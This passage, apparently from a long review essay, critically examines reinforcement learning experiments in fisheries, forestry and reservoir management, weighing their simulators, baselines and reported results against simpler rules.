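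The trophy results also depend on how well the search tuned each rule. The tuned precautionary rule scored 88.5, but with its lower two numbers set close to zero it becomes a constant rate, which scored 96.4. The network with total weight could also have produced a constant rate. Both searches therefore missed a better rule, falling short by about 8 and 4 percent respectively, so small differences between tuned rules may come from the search rather than the kind of rule.

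Anglers would get a larger trophy catch, but in some years they could keep nothing. The trophy reward doesn't penalize these years because it gives no weight to steadiness. The learned rule also reduces fishing as the total weight of fish rises beyond a certain point, which the study calls highly non-intuitive. A manager would want to know whether this serves a purpose or is another leftover from training.

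A trial in real Alberta lakes would take about 2,000 years to show that the tuned rule yields a larger catch than the constant rate. This estimate assumes 15 lakes under each rule, independent recruitment, results as variable as in the simulator, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The trophy gain is much larger relative to the noise, but confirming it would still take about a century.

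### Learning with only 500 years of experience

The walleye networks were scored only after training. In Rawat's experiment, each method had to manage a simulated fishery while it was still learning, and losses counted from the first year. The limit was 500 yearly steps, about one twelve-thousandth of the training for a walleye network.

The fish stock grows logistically, with r = 0.4 and K = 10, plus random variation. It starts at its carrying capacity, and the largest sustainable catch is 1 unit a year. Profit from a catch h is 2h − 0.1h², so each extra unit is worth slightly less than the one before. No method could take more than 1.5 units in a year.

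Two of the learners were model-based, meaning they estimated the fishery's dynamics and used the estimates to plan. Both assumed logistic growth, fitted the growth rate r and carrying capacity K by least squares, and solved the planning problem again after every 25 observations. One was given the profit formula, and the other also estimated the formula's price and cost. Q-learning was model-free, so it did not estimate the dynamics. Its table covered 30 stock levels and 21 possible catches. A genetic algorithm kept 30 candidate constant catches and repeatedly recombined the more successful ones.

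Rawat measured the profit that each method lost compared with a manager who knew the true model. The constant catch of 0.5 earns 0.975 a year, which implies that the best policy earned about 935 in total. The last column uses that figure:

| Method | Profit lost over 500 years (average of 20 runs) | Share of the best policy's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based, profit formula known | 14 | 1.5% |
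| Model-based, profit formula estimated | 15 | 1.6% |
| Q-learning | 275 | 29% |
| Constant catch of 0.5 | 447 | 48% |
| Genetic algorithm | 706 | 76% |
| Highest profit each year | 753 | 81% |

The last method ignored the future and took the highest profit available each year. It caught 1.5 units a year, 50% more than the stock could sustain. It earned more than the best policy until the stock collapsed, within about 15 years. After that, it caught whatever grew back by chance and earned about a sixth as much as the best policy. In a ten-year trial, this method would have ranked above the best policy. The genetic algorithm made a similar mistake in some runs, partly because it compared candidate catches by a single year's profit.

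Both model-based learners came close to the best policy because they had very little to learn. Their estimates of r and K settled within the first hundred steps, which would be a century in a real fishery surveyed once a year. Q-learning had 630 table entries to fill and only 500 observations, so it could not try every catch at every stock level even once. It also could not use a good result at one stock level to predict what would happen at a neighbouring level.

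Rawat acknowledges that the design deliberately favours methods with the right structure. The model-based learners knew the shape of the growth curve and measured the stock without error. The experiment therefore shows how much correct knowledge of a fishery helps, but not how these methods would compare if that knowledge were slightly wrong.

Q-learning's win over the constant catch is also less impressive than it looks, because the constant catch was only half the sustainable maximum. By my calculation with the same profit formula, a constant catch of 0.8 would have lost about 167, much less than Q-learning's loss of 275, with very little risk of collapse. Choosing 0.8 requires a rough idea of r and K, but Q-learning had similar help, because Rawat used their true values to set the 1.5-unit limit on catches.

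### Fisheries with many species and fleets

Simulators used for fisheries advice can be much more detailed than these. *Navigating complexity* (2026) models snapper and grouper fisheries off the southeastern United States, with several species and both recreational and other fishing. It compares 16 scenarios specified in advance. They include cutting all fishing effort by 25 or 75 percent, cutting only recreational effort, and closing offshore waters or a single region.

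The analysts tested each measure separately to isolate its effect, although managers could combine some of them. RL could search the combinations and adjust them from year to year. A learned mixture of closures and effort cuts would be harder to explain, though, because it would not show which measure produced the benefit. *Mathematical Modeling of Adaptive Fishery Management Using Reinforcement Learning* takes a step toward this use of RL by extending a bioeconomic model of three Moroccan species.

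Simple rules are improving as well. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compares rules for three stocks whose recruitment changes over time. Rules that adapted to the changes left more fish in the water during poor periods and produced higher catches when conditions improved. The three-species experiment with a declining growth rate compared PPO with rules that had fixed settings. A rule that updated its thresholds as growth slowed would have been harder to beat.

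### One simulator for training and scoring

Each learned rule in the walleye and three-species experiments was tested on the same equations used to train it. The 500 walleye test episodes contained new random events, but bumper generations still had a 2.5 percent chance of occurring each year, and fish still grew at the same rate. Running more episodes would shrink the standard errors but would not reveal mistakes in the model.

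*Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* (2024) simulated North Sea cod under many combinations of harvest rule, climate and biological parameters. Fishing pressure generally had the most influence on whether management met its goals, but uncertainty about how many young fish a spawning stock produces had a similar influence. A comparison of harvest rules that keeps those biological parameters fixed therefore leaves out one of the largest sources of failure.

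The trophy rule shows how a learned policy can depend on one assumption. In the walleye model, a fish's weight depends only on its age, so a low mean weight reliably indicates a young population. If crowding slowed growth in a real lake, the mean weight could also be low because old fish were small. The rule might then keep the fishery closed even though the fish were already old enough to catch.

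The simulated manager also sets the share of fish to be caught, and the simulator applies it to the true stock even when the survey is wrong. Alberta's managers set a catch limit instead. If the survey overestimates the stock by 10 percent, a limit based on that estimate allows a catch that is 10 percent too large. The constant rate benefits most from this simplification because it needs no survey in the simulator.

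For the same reason, the default precautionary rule's poor scores are weak evidence against it. Its low maximum rate and early closures are meant to limit the harm when managers have misjudged the stock or how fast it grows. The walleye simulator includes modest survey errors but no mistakes about growth, and none of its three rewards contains a separate penalty for a depleted stock. The scores therefore reflect the catch lost to caution but very little of the protection caution might provide. The tuned rule takes up to 63 percent of the catchable fish in a year, so its results would suffer more if the simulator overestimates how quickly they return.

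Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suggest in the three-species study that RL will probably need training on a range of models before managers can use it. Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues instead use recorded data for training in *Model-based offline reinforcement learning for sustainable fishery management*. Training on several models would make a rule less dependent on any one of them, but analysts would still have to test it on a model not used in training.

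## Simulation experiments in forestry

Backéus, Eriksson and Garcia point out that forest planners have usually fixed their decisions in advance, whatever happens to the forest afterwards. An RL policy can respond to events, for example by delaying a thinning after a poor seed year or felling a damaged stand early. Researchers at the University of Helsinki and Aalto University in Finland have trained such policies on detailed models of a single stand.

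### Stands with many kinds of tree

*Reinforcement Learning in Optimizing Forest Management* (Malo, Tahvonen and colleagues, 2021) simulates a stand with several species and a range of tree sizes. At each step the policy clear-cuts the stand, thins it or leaves it alone. If it thins, it also chooses how many trees of each species and size to remove. The policy can therefore choose between *rotation forestry*, in which the owner fells the whole stand and replants it, and *continuous cover forestry*, in which the owner removes only some of the trees at a time, every few decades, and natural seedlings replace them.

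When the simulated stand grew without randomness, the algorithm reproduced solutions that researchers had already computed by slower methods. Back (2022), in *AI for Optimal and Sustainable Forest Management*, reports that those methods can take days or weeks unless the analyst simplifies the problem. This check resembles the comparison of learned harvest rules with constant escapement, but the policy here involves many more choices. The match is good evidence that RL can assign credit across a whole rotation, at least when no noise hides the effect of a thinning.

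Malo and colleagues then added random growth and natural disasters. Random growth led to a more diverse mix of species. The number of natural seedlings varied greatly from one period to the next, but the best policy was nearly the same as if regeneration were always average, which economists call *certainty equivalence*.

Disasters had a larger effect. The risk of disaster acted much like a higher interest rate, as it does in Faustmann's formula, where the owner responds by felling earlier. Malo and colleagues' policy could also give up clear-cuts, and the risk tended to move the optimum from rotation forestry to continuous cover. One likely reason is that a replanted stand costs money at once and earns most of its income decades later, so a higher interest rate sharply lowers its value. Under continuous cover, natural seedlings save the owner the planting cost, and regular harvests bring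 in income sooner.

### What simpler models miss

Malo and colleagues used a *size-structured* model, which sorts trees into diameter classes and moves a share of each class up at every step. *Optimizing high-dimensional stochastic forestry via reinforcement learning* (Tahvonen, Suominen and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that also tracks the trees' ages, with random timber prices added, and compares simpler models against it. Using models that describe a stand with only one or two numbers lost a high fraction of the attainable income. The size-structured model overestimated profits, gave different harvest times and weakened the effects of randomness.

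Sorting trees into classes can distort growth. Suppose the classes are 5 centimetres wide and every tree grows 2 centimetres in each five-year step. The model moves 40 percent of the trees up a class at each step. After 25 years, every real tree has grown by 10 centimetres, or two classes. In the model, about a third of the trees have gained three or more classes, and another third have gained one or none. A simulated owner can fell the fast growers early and leave the others, although real trees in this example all grow at the same rate. This may account for some of the overestimated profit.

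The criticism also applies to the 2021 results. If a size-structured model weakens the effects of randomness, it could make certainty equivalence look more accurate than it is. The switch to continuous cover may be more robust, because a disaster that destroys a stand does so in either kind of model. However, the risk level at which the switch occurs could well differ.

Tahvonen and colleagues assume in their comparison that the detailed model is correct. They show how much an owner would lose by simplifying it, but not how closely it matches a real forest.

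### A price on carbon

Forest owners who are paid for the carbon their trees absorb, and charged for the carbon that harvesting releases, have a reason to let the trees stand longer. *Assessing economic benefits and costs of carbon sinks in boreal rotation forestry* (Parkatti, Suominen and colleagues, 2024) used RL to choose the rotation length and the timing and intensity of thinning for Scots pine. The model counts carbon in living trees, soil and wood products. At 1 percent interest, raising the price of carbon dioxide from zero to €100 a tonne increased the discounted carbon uptake by 83 percent and the long-run carbon stock by 122 percent. At high enough prices, the policy was to clear-cut without thinning, and further price increases postponed the clear-cuts.

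The extra carbon storage was worth 1.9 to 3.7 times what it cost, depending on the price and the interest rate. Parkatti and colleagues also found that a stand can be worth keeping after its volume or total carbon has started to fall. Felling every stand as soon as it stops gaining wood would therefore mean felling some too early.

The pine study considered only rotation forestry. Tahvonen, Suominen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing high-dimensional forestry for wood production and carbon sinks*, also allowed continuous cover. They found that a carbon price moved the optimum from continuous cover to clear-cuts with long rotations, the opposite of disaster risk's effect, and that a long rotation stored more carbon on average than never harvesting.

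A master's thesis from the same group shows how suddenly the best policy can change. Gnista (2024), in *Economic optimization of boreal Norway spruce forest management with coarse woody debris*, used RL on a simulated spruce stand in central Finland, with five-year steps and no end date. The long steps make credit assignment easier. The best policies were as follows:

| Carbon dioxide price (per tonne) | 1% interest | 2% interest | 3% interest |
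|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | Continuous cover, harvest every 30 years | Continuous cover, every 25 years | Continuous cover, every 25 years |
| €100 | Continuous cover, every 30 years | Continuous cover, every 30 years | Continuous cover, every 35 years |
| €120 | Clear-cut every 240 years, with thinning | Continuous cover, every 35 years | Continuous cover, at intervals of 30 to 205 years |
| €140 | Clear-cut every 250 years, with thinning | Continuous cover, every 40 years | No harvest |
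| €200 | Clear-cut every 280 years, with thinning | No harvest | No harvest |

At 1 percent interest, raising the price from zero to €100 changes very little. Somewhere between €100 and €120, the policy switches from a harvest every 30 years to a clear-cut every 240 years. At the switching point both policies are worth the same, so a small error in the growth or soil model could reverse the recommendation. The owner would lose little by choosing the wrong policy, but the resulting forests would look completely different.

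Gnista also gave dead wood a value, because many threatened species depend on it. At 1 percent interest, keeping 20 cubic metres of large dead wood per hectare reduced the discounted value of timber production by less than 10 percent, and keeping 40 reduced it by less than 20 percent.

### BoreaRL: carbon and frozen ground

The Finnish studies mostly reward timber and carbon. BoreaRL, which Dsouza and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, adds a reward for protecting permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year. It also models the physics in much more detail, calculating the flows of heat, water and carbon in 17,520 half-hour steps for each simulated year. It tracks the temperatures of the canopy, trunks, snow and two soil layers, and includes random fires and insect outbreaks.

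Trees can both cool and warm frozen ground. Conifers catch snow before it lands, so the soil has less insulation from the winter cold, but their dark needles absorb more sunlight and warm the stand. Deciduous trees reflect more sunlight, but they let deep snow build up and insulate the ground.

Each episode lasts 50 years, with one choice a year from 25 combinations of tree density and conifer share. The carbon reward is mainly the year's change in stored carbon, with penalties for unrealistic amounts of carbon and overcrowding. The permafrost reward for a year is

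(cooling − 2.5 × warming)/40

where cooling and warming are the heat flowing out of and into the permafrost, in megajoules per square metre. The factor of 2.5 reflects the fact that thawing is often irreversible. Both rewards stay between −1 and 1, so neither can exceed 50 over an episode.

Dsouza and colleagues trained policies in two ways. In fixed-site training, the site's properties stay constant and the weather follows a set pattern. In varied-site training, each episode draws a new site between 56 and 65 degrees north, with its own soil, climate and random weather.

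Policies that received only the carbon reward improved quickly in both settings and raised the density to about 1,280 trees per hectare. Policies that received only the permafrost reward hardly improved in either. They kept about 1,000 trees per hectare and favoured deciduous species, but Dsouza and colleagues caution that this may be only because the policies failed to learn.

For the main comparison, they trained policies on varied sites with both rewards. A number between 0 and 1 told each policy how much weight to give carbon, with the rest going to permafrost. Its score was the weighted total of the two rewards over 50 years, averaged over several weights:

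| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with site selection | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| PPO | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Keep 1,000 trees per hectare | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Restore 100% conifers | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Policy gradient (EUPG) | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Never change the density | −2.5 | 2.4 |
| Add 100 trees per hectare every year | −3.2 | 6.1 |

PPO without site selection did about as well as the simple rule of keeping 1,000 trees per hectare. The 0.4 difference between them could be chance, given how much scores varied between episodes. EUPG, the other learned policy, did clearly worse than this rule. PPO with site selection led by too much for the choice of evaluation episodes to explain, but each method had only one training run on varied sites, so the table can't show how much a second run would have differed.

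### Why was permafrost harder?

Dsouza and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to delay and noise. Carbon gives clear, immediate feedback, while heat reaches the frozen ground slowly and irregularly. They add that the extra penalty for warming increases the difficulty.

Random weather can't be the main cause, because permafrost policies also hardly improved in fixed-site training, where temperature doesn't vary randomly. Delay is also a weaker explanation than it first appears, because the simulator gives the permafrost reward every year and young trees take years to affect either reward. The lower soil layer stores heat, which delays some of the response, but the permafrost beneath it has a fixed temperature. The simulator therefore leaves out the slow warming that might make a mistake in year 5 visible only in year 40.

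The form of the reward seems to explain little. When Dsouza and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats warming and cooling equally, PPO's score rose only from 4.7 to 5.2. PPO may not have learned more even then, since dropping the extra penalty for warming would raise the score of an unchanged policy.

Another possibility is that the manager has little influence over the result. The effects of snow and sunlight partly cancel out, so changing the number of conifers may alter the heat flow only slightly. The effect would then be weak rather than delayed, and better credit assignment could help only to a limited extent. Dsouza and colleagues' analysis partly supports this, because they found that the choice of site largely determined how well a policy could protect permafrost.

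An analyst could measure this influence by holding each of the 25 actions constant for 50 years on one fixed site and comparing the permafrost scores. At five to seven seconds per episode, this would take less than three minutes. Nearly equal scores would suggest that the policies had little to learn, while a wide range would show that training had missed an available improvement.

Testing longer training would also be useful. BoreaRL's policies were trained for 100,000 yearly steps on fixed sites and 300,000 on varied ones, while the walleye networks were trained for 6 million.

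### What site selection achieved

The best method in the table trained on only some of the sites. A neural network gave each site a score, and PPO skipped sites that scored below a threshold. Dsouza and colleagues set this network's parameters at random and never trained them, so it had not learned which sites were useful. Only the threshold changed, falling slightly when PPO did better on the selected sites than on the skipped ones and rising slightly when it did worse.

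The selected sites were much easier. They were mostly north of 60 degrees, with a potential warming of about 0.5 megajoules, compared with about 8 for the rejected sites. If these are yearly totals, as in the reward formula, warming alone would lower a policy's score over 50 years by about 25 points on a typical rejected site and by fewer than 2 on a typical selected one. That gap is larger than any difference between methods in the table. A different random network would have ranked the sites differently and might have rejected the cold ones.

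It therefore matters a great deal whether the 100 evaluation episodes for each weight included sites like those PPO had skipped. Dsouza and colleagues report that every episode had its own random seed, but not whether the selector also filtered the evaluation sites. If it did, part of the lead comes from an easier test. Testing all the trained policies on the same sites would settle the question.

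The separate scores for carbon and permafrost add to this doubt:

| Method | Weight on carbon | Carbon score | Permafrost score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with site selection | 0 | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| PPO with site selection | 1 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| PPO | 0 | 8.8 | −0.2 |
| PPO | 1 | 7.1 | −1.5 |

With site selection, PPO responded strongly to the weight on carbon. Its permafrost score, however, was almost as high when permafrost had no weight as when it had all the weight, as one would expect if the score depended mostly on the sites. Without site selection, PPO stored more carbon when carbon had no weight than when it had all the weight, so this policy had not learned to use the weight.

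Dsouza and colleagues suggest that the better policy protects permafrost with moderate densities and mixed species, which shade and cool the ground over long growing seasons. Episodes with longer growing seasons tended to have better permafrost scores (correlation 0.65). But BoreaRL draws the start and end of the growing season as properties of the site, so the correlation is weak evidence about management. Dsouza and colleagues describe BoreaRL as a tool for experiments and say it would need calibration against field data before anyone used it to manage a forest.

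### Wind and fire across many stands

Wind and fire link the stands of a forest, since felling one can expose its neighbour to storms. Planning must therefore consider them together, which makes the number of possible states enormous. *Planning Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Forsell, 2009) studies a 1,200-hectare estate divided into 623 stands. If each stand had only ten possible states, the estate would have 10⁶²³. Forsell used models in which each stand's future depends only on its own state and its neighbours' states. On three smaller test problems, some of the RL algorithms found nearly optimal policies using only simulated outcomes.

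Forsell used a related planning method to account for wind risk across the full estate. This raised the expected value by less than 2 percent and left the treatment of most stands unchanged. Forsell cautions that the model needs refinement before anyone draws firm conclusions.

Interactions between stands can reverse the usual advice to fell earlier when disasters are likely. Forsell describes an earlier model of 16 stands in which felling later could be better, because uncut stands shelter neighbouring ones from the wind.

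The trade-off over time is clearer with fire. Putting out a small fire limits the damage now but leaves dead wood and undergrowth to fuel a later one. Houtman, Montgomery and colleagues (2013) explain in *Allowing a wildfire to burn* that letting a fire burn may reduce the cost of fighting later fires. United States federal spending on fighting wildfires averaged $2.8 billion a year from 2018 to 2022, according to News From The States' *Montana researchers say quick wildfire suppression leads to larger, more intense fires*.

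Houtman and colleagues simulated 100 years of fires, plant growth and firefighting to estimate these savings, and concluded that the savings "may be substantial". A century is long enough for most purposes, because with a yearly discount factor of 0.97, the savings after year 100 make up less than 5 percent of the value of a constant yearly saving. But the estimate covers only the cost of fighting fires. A complete comparison would also count the good and bad effects of fires on timber, homes and habitats.

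Researchers at the University of Montana ran thousands of simulations to compare wildfire strategies, from no firefighting to crews that arrive within an hour. One strategy only monitored low- and moderate-intensity fires and sent crews when a fire began to intensify. The researchers found that aggressive firefighting made large fires burn more land, and at higher intensity, Missoula Current reported.

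Both wildfire studies evaluate choices that people specified in advance. RL could choose a response to each fire based on the weather, the fuel and the nearby buildings. Its reward would have to cover many decades, because a reward based only on each season's costs would give no credit for letting a fire burn. The simulator would also have to model rare extreme fires accurately. These fires do much of the damage, but there is little data on them.

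### Forests unlike those on record

Growth models describe forests as they were when foresters measured them. Some of the best policies for Gnista's spruce stand leave 240 years or more between clear-cuts, but the model holds the mean yearly temperature at 3.3°C throughout and has no separate term for fires, storms or insects.

*The future of European forest disturbance regimes*, a 2026 policy brief from the European Forest Institute (EFI), describes projections from a deep learning model of damage by fire, wind and bark beetles until 2100. Researchers trained the model on satellite records and on forest simulations from about 13,000 locations. Compared with 1986–2020, the model projects that the area damaged each year in 2081–2100 will be 31 percent larger with mild climate change, 61 percent larger with moderate change and up to 122 percent larger with severe change. Damage in 1986–2020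 was already the highest in at least 170 years.

Suppose a stand had a 0.5 percent chance of destruction each year in the recent past. The next table applies the projected increases to that figure and holds each rate constant. It compares the 240-year rotation with the 41-year rotation that was best at 3 percent interest in the earlier Faustmann example:

| Climate change | Yearly chance of destruction | Chance of surviving 41 years | Chance of surviving 240 years |
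|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond 1986–2020 | 0.5% | 81% | 30% |
| Mild | 0.66% | 76% | 21% |
| Moderate | 0.81% | 72% | 14% |
| Severe | 1.11% | 63% | 7% |

A policy with short rotations loses some of its value in a more dangerous climate, and one that stores carbon in very old trees might rarely reach its planned harvest. The projected increases are averages for Europe, and EFI's *Forest damage in Europe could double by 2100, major study warns* reports that they are largest in the south and west. Increases may be smaller in northern Europe, with some local hotspots, so the table probably overstates the change for a Finnish stand.

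An owner of a single stand could not detect even the severe increase within a lifetime. An owner of 623 stands would lose about seven a year instead of three, and could notice an abrupt change of that size in about two years if the losses were independent. In practice, the change would be gradual, and one storm can flatten many stands at once, which makes the yearly count far more erratic.

Analysts could train policies on these projections instead of on past rates, but the projections assume that forest management won't change. A policy that planted different species or felled trees earlier would change how much of the forest burned or blew down, so the simulator would need to recalculate the damage for each policy. The projections also keep extreme winds at historical levels because future winds are so uncertain.

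## Simulation experiments in water management

Reservoir operators usually see the effect of a release within days or months, and many have long records. The record for Lake Como in northern Italy gives the daily water level, inflow and demand from 1946 to 2010. The inflows come from rain and snow upstream, so they would have been the same whatever the operator released. An analyst can therefore replay them to see how another policy would have performed over the same years. A fishery's record doesn't allow this, because each year's catch affected the number of fish in the next.

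Decisions about multi-year storage, groundwater and new dams can take as long to show results as decisions in forestry. Most of the RL experiments deal with operating existing reservoirs, where results appear sooner.

### From fitted Q-iteration to policy search

One of the earlier RL methods for reservoirs was *fitted Q-iteration*, which Andrea Castelletti, Francesca Pianosi and others adapted to water systems. It learns from a fixed batch of examples, each with a storage level, a release, the reward and the next storage level. The first pass fits a regression model that predicts the immediate reward from the storage and the release. Each later pass adds γ times the best predicted value at the next storage level to each reward, then fits the model again. With monthly steps, the predictions cover a year after 12 passes. The regression model also estimates values between similar storage levels,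 so the analyst doesn't need to divide storage into a grid.

Fitted Q-iteration, like ordinary Q-learning, needs a single reward. If a reservoir serves both hydropower and flood control, the analyst has to weight the two goals and train again for every new set of weights. Pianosi, Castelletti and Restelli (2013), in *Tree-based fitted Q-iteration*, avoided retraining by extending the value estimate to cover all the weights, so that one training run produces a policy for every combination. *Nested algorithms for optimal reservoir operation* describes a comparison of fitted Q-iteration with a search over policy parameters. Fitted Q-iteration did better when nobody knew what shape the policy should have, and was slightly less accurate when the search could use that knowledge.

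Newer algorithms now have to compete with *evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search* (EMODPS). Giuliani, Castelletti and colleagues, in *Curses, tradeoffs, and scalable management*, tested it on the Hoa Binh reservoir in Vietnam, which generates electricity and protects Hanoi from floods. It works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses what the policy observes and what form it takes. The Hoa Binh policy sees the time of year, the storage, the previous day's inflow and the previous day's flow in two other rivers that affect Hanoi. It adds up several bell-shaped functions, each centred on particular conditions, such as a nearly full reservoir in May. With six functions, the policy has 66 adjustable numbers.
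2. An evolutionary algorithm draws many sets of these numbers at random.
3. The simulator runs each candidate policy through the eight years from 1962 to 1969 in daily steps. It records two scores, the average electricity production and a penalty for high water in Hanoi.
4. The algorithm drops any policy that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other is at least as good on both scores and better on one. It combines and slightly alters the remaining policies to create new candidates.
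5. The algorithm repeats the third and fourth steps, here until it has evaluated 500,000 policies. About 150,000 evaluations, or 50 minutes of computing, would have been enough.

The search produces a set of policies that approximates the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that no possible policy dominates. Along the front, producing more electricity always means accepting more flooding. The authorities can see the compromises before deciding how much each goal matters.

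Analysts often compare two such sets by their *hypervolume*. Suppose each objective has a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Policy A scores 0.9 for electricity and 0.3 for flood protection, policy B scores 0.6 for both, and policy C scores 0.2 and 0.9. On a graph, each policy covers the rectangle between its own point and the worst corner. The three rectangles together cover an area of 0.51, but only 0.39 without B, so a set scores higher if it includes good compromises as well as extremes. With more objectives, the area becomes a volume. Its size also depends on where the analyst places the worst corner, and a very distant corner makes all sets look similar.

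Giuliani and colleagues compared their EMODPS policies with stochastic dynamic programming on the years 1995 to 2004, which neither method had used for training. Dynamic programming did much worse, even when the EMODPS policies used only the date and the storage as inputs. Dynamic programming finds the best policy only if its model is right, and this model treated each day's inflow as independent of the previous day's, although river floods usually last for days. Giuliani and colleagues expect that a better inflow model would have helped but would have required more states and more computing. EMODPS needed no inflow model because it replayed the recorded flows.

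The EMODPS policies also did worse in the later years than in the training years. Policies built from small neural networks declined most. Some had outperformed the bell-shaped functions in training, but in the later years the bell-shaped functions dominated all of them. Giuliani and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and too many parameters. By their own formulas, however, the neural network had only 43 parameters, compared with 66 for the bell-shaped functions. Its parameters could range from −10,000 to 10,000, while those of the bell-shaped functions had to lie between −1 and 1. This wider range may explain the overfitting better than the number of parameters does.

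EMODPS becomes less reliable as problems grow. Giuliani and Castelletti report in *Diagnostic Assessment of the Difficulty using Direct Policy Search* that a problem on the Susquehanna River with six objectives and 32 adjustable numbers was very challenging for modern evolutionary algorithms. Replacing the historical inflows with random ones made the problem significantly harder.

The boundary between EMODPS and RL also depends on labelling. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (2025) extends EMODPS so that the search also chooses how to use short-range and seasonal forecasts for Lake Como, and calls the result RL.

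### The Nile benchmark

*The Emerging Global Threat of Salt Contamination of Water Supplies* describes multi-objective RL as a recent development of the methods for designing reservoir policies. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025) used a simulation of the Nile to test whether multi-objective RL improves on EMODPS.

The simulated river has four dams: the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in Ethiopia, Roseires and Sennar in Sudan, and the High Aswan Dam in Egypt. Every month for 20 years, the policy decides what percentage of the water to release from each. It sees the month and the storage behind each dam. The four objectives reflect a real dispute between the three countries:

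- a small irrigation shortfall in Egypt
- a small irrigation shortfall in Sudan
- a water level at Aswan high enough to generate power
- high electricity production at the Ethiopian dam

Osika and colleagues compared EMODPS with three RL algorithms. GPI-LS and CAPQL learn policies for different weightings of the objectives, while PCN trains one network to aim for whatever combination of results the analyst requests. Averaged over five training runs, the results were as follows:

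| Method | Hypervolume (% of EMODPS) | Policies in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 100% | 327 |
| GPI-LS | 68% | 41 |
| PCN | 10% | 51 |
| CAPQL | 1% | 9 |

The paper's text puts both PCN and CAPQL at 10 to 11 percent of EMODPS's hypervolume, but its table puts CAPQL at 1 percent. The 1 percent matches the hypervolumes in the table, which are 2.03 million for CAPQL and 221 million for EMODPS. If the CAPQL hypervolume were too low by a factor of ten, the correct figure would be 9 percent, which still wouldn't match the text, though CAPQL ranks last either way.

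A hypervolume of 68 percent may reflect only a small shortfall on each objective, because the measure multiplies four objectives together. GPI-LS would score 68 percent if it fell about 9 percent short on every objective, measured from the worst corner. For PCN, the equivalent shortfall is more than 40 percent. The real shortfalls are probably uneven. GPI-LS covered a wide range of compromises but left large gaps between them.

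Some of the gaps may come from weighting the objectives. A weighted sum cannot find policies where the Pareto front curves inwards. Giuliani and colleagues saw the same problem at Hoa Binh, where dynamic programming with weighted objectives produced only four distinct compromises.

The methods also used very different amounts of simulation. Each RL algorithm trained for 200,000 monthly time steps, or about 833 simulated periods of 20 years. EMODPS used 20,000 policy evaluations. If each evaluation covered a full 20-year period, EMODPS used 4.8 million time steps, 24 times as many as each RL algorithm.

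Osika and colleagues chose both budgets by observing when the results stopped improving. This makes it less likely that the RL algorithms needed longer runs, but more runs might have helped. For GPI-LS and PCN, merging the sets from the five runs produced more policies than an average run did, which suggests that different runs found different parts of the front. A single EMODPS run found about as many policies as all five together. With 4.8 million steps, GPI-LS could have made 24 runs and merged the results. A fairer comparison would plot hypervolume against the number of simulated steps for every method, and also against computing time, which the paper does not report.

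The benchmark is good evidence that these three algorithms, used as their developers might use them, map the trade-offs on this river less well than EMODPS. It is weak evidence about which method learns more from the same amount of experience, but that matters less here than it would on a real river, because an analyst can easily simulate several million months. The comparison also left out methods that use gradients computed through the simulator, such as those Aroosh and Taitler tested on simulated reservoir networks.

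Giving the policies more information might help every method. At Hoa Binh, policies that received recent river flows dominated those that received only the date and the storage. The Nile policies receive no flow data, so they can't detect the start of a drought until the reservoirs begin to empty.

### One lake and many reservoirs

In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) used the Lake Como record to build a test for RL researchers. Each day, the policy receives the lake level, average recent demand and the time of year, and sets how much water to release. The reward penalises unmet demand, wasted water and levels that are too high or too low. Salaorni and colleagues trained PPO on 52 years of the record and tested it on the next 13.

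PPO trained for 200,000 daily steps, or about ten passes through the 52 years. In the test years it scored higher and avoided overflows much more effectively than all four comparison rules: releasing a random amount, always releasing the middle of the possible range, always releasing the maximum, and following a moving average of past demand.

Unlike PPO, none of these rules uses the lake level. PPO's clearest advantage was in preventing overflows, for which the level is the most useful thing to know. A rule that meets demand and releases extra water when the lake is nearly full would be a much stronger comparison, and it would have only one or two numbers to tune. An analyst could also use the record to reconstruct what the lake's operators actually released and compare PPO with them.

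Lake Como's level can also change quickly. In the simulator, with no inflow, fully open gates would lower the lake through almost its entire operating range in about ten days. Each episode lasts one year, and the daily discount factor of 0.995 gives an effective horizon of 200 days. The test therefore shows that PPO can manage floods and seasonal demand, but not whether it would save water for a multi-year drought.

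In a network of reservoirs, the water one operator releases becomes another's inflow. *MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2026) gives each reservoir its own RL policy and coordinates the policies with three rules borrowed from models of starling flocks. The first rule rewards a reservoir for releasing about as much as its neighbours, the second for differing from them, and the third for meeting the river's ecological needs jointly with them. Changing the weights of the rules makes the reservoirs act more alike or more independently.

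Fu and colleagues trained MARLIN on hourly data from 2019 to 2023 for 25 reservoirs in California's Central Valley. They tested it on data from 2024, a year that included heavy storms, a spring drought and a summer heatwave. MARLIN reached a final performance of 78.9 percent. Three established methods for training several RL policies together reached 64.2 percent (MADDPG), 62.1 percent (MAPPO) and 59.8 percent (QMIX).

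MARLIN also made decisions faster than a central controller that plans for the whole network at once. For 100 reservoirs, MARLIN took 0.02 seconds per decision and the central controller took 0.39 seconds. This difference hardly matters to operators who change releases hourly or daily, and it becomes important only for networks far larger than the one in California. At 10,000 reservoirs, MARLIN took about two seconds and the central controller failed to finish.

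The paper also presents the variety of MARLIN's strategies as a sign of good coordination. It reports 202 distinct groups of strategies on a grid of 50 by 50 reservoirs, compared with 12 for a baseline, and 947 compared with 59 on a grid of 100 by 100. The same four numbers appear in an earlier paper, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Reservoir Management via Murmuration Intelligence* (Fu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), where they come from an experiment without any learning. In that experiment, each point on a square grid held one number, which fixed rules adjusted in response to its neighbours' numbers. The baseline averaged neighbouring numbers. A rule that pushes neighbouring numbers apart will create more groups than one that averages them, so these counts don't measure how well anyone manages water.

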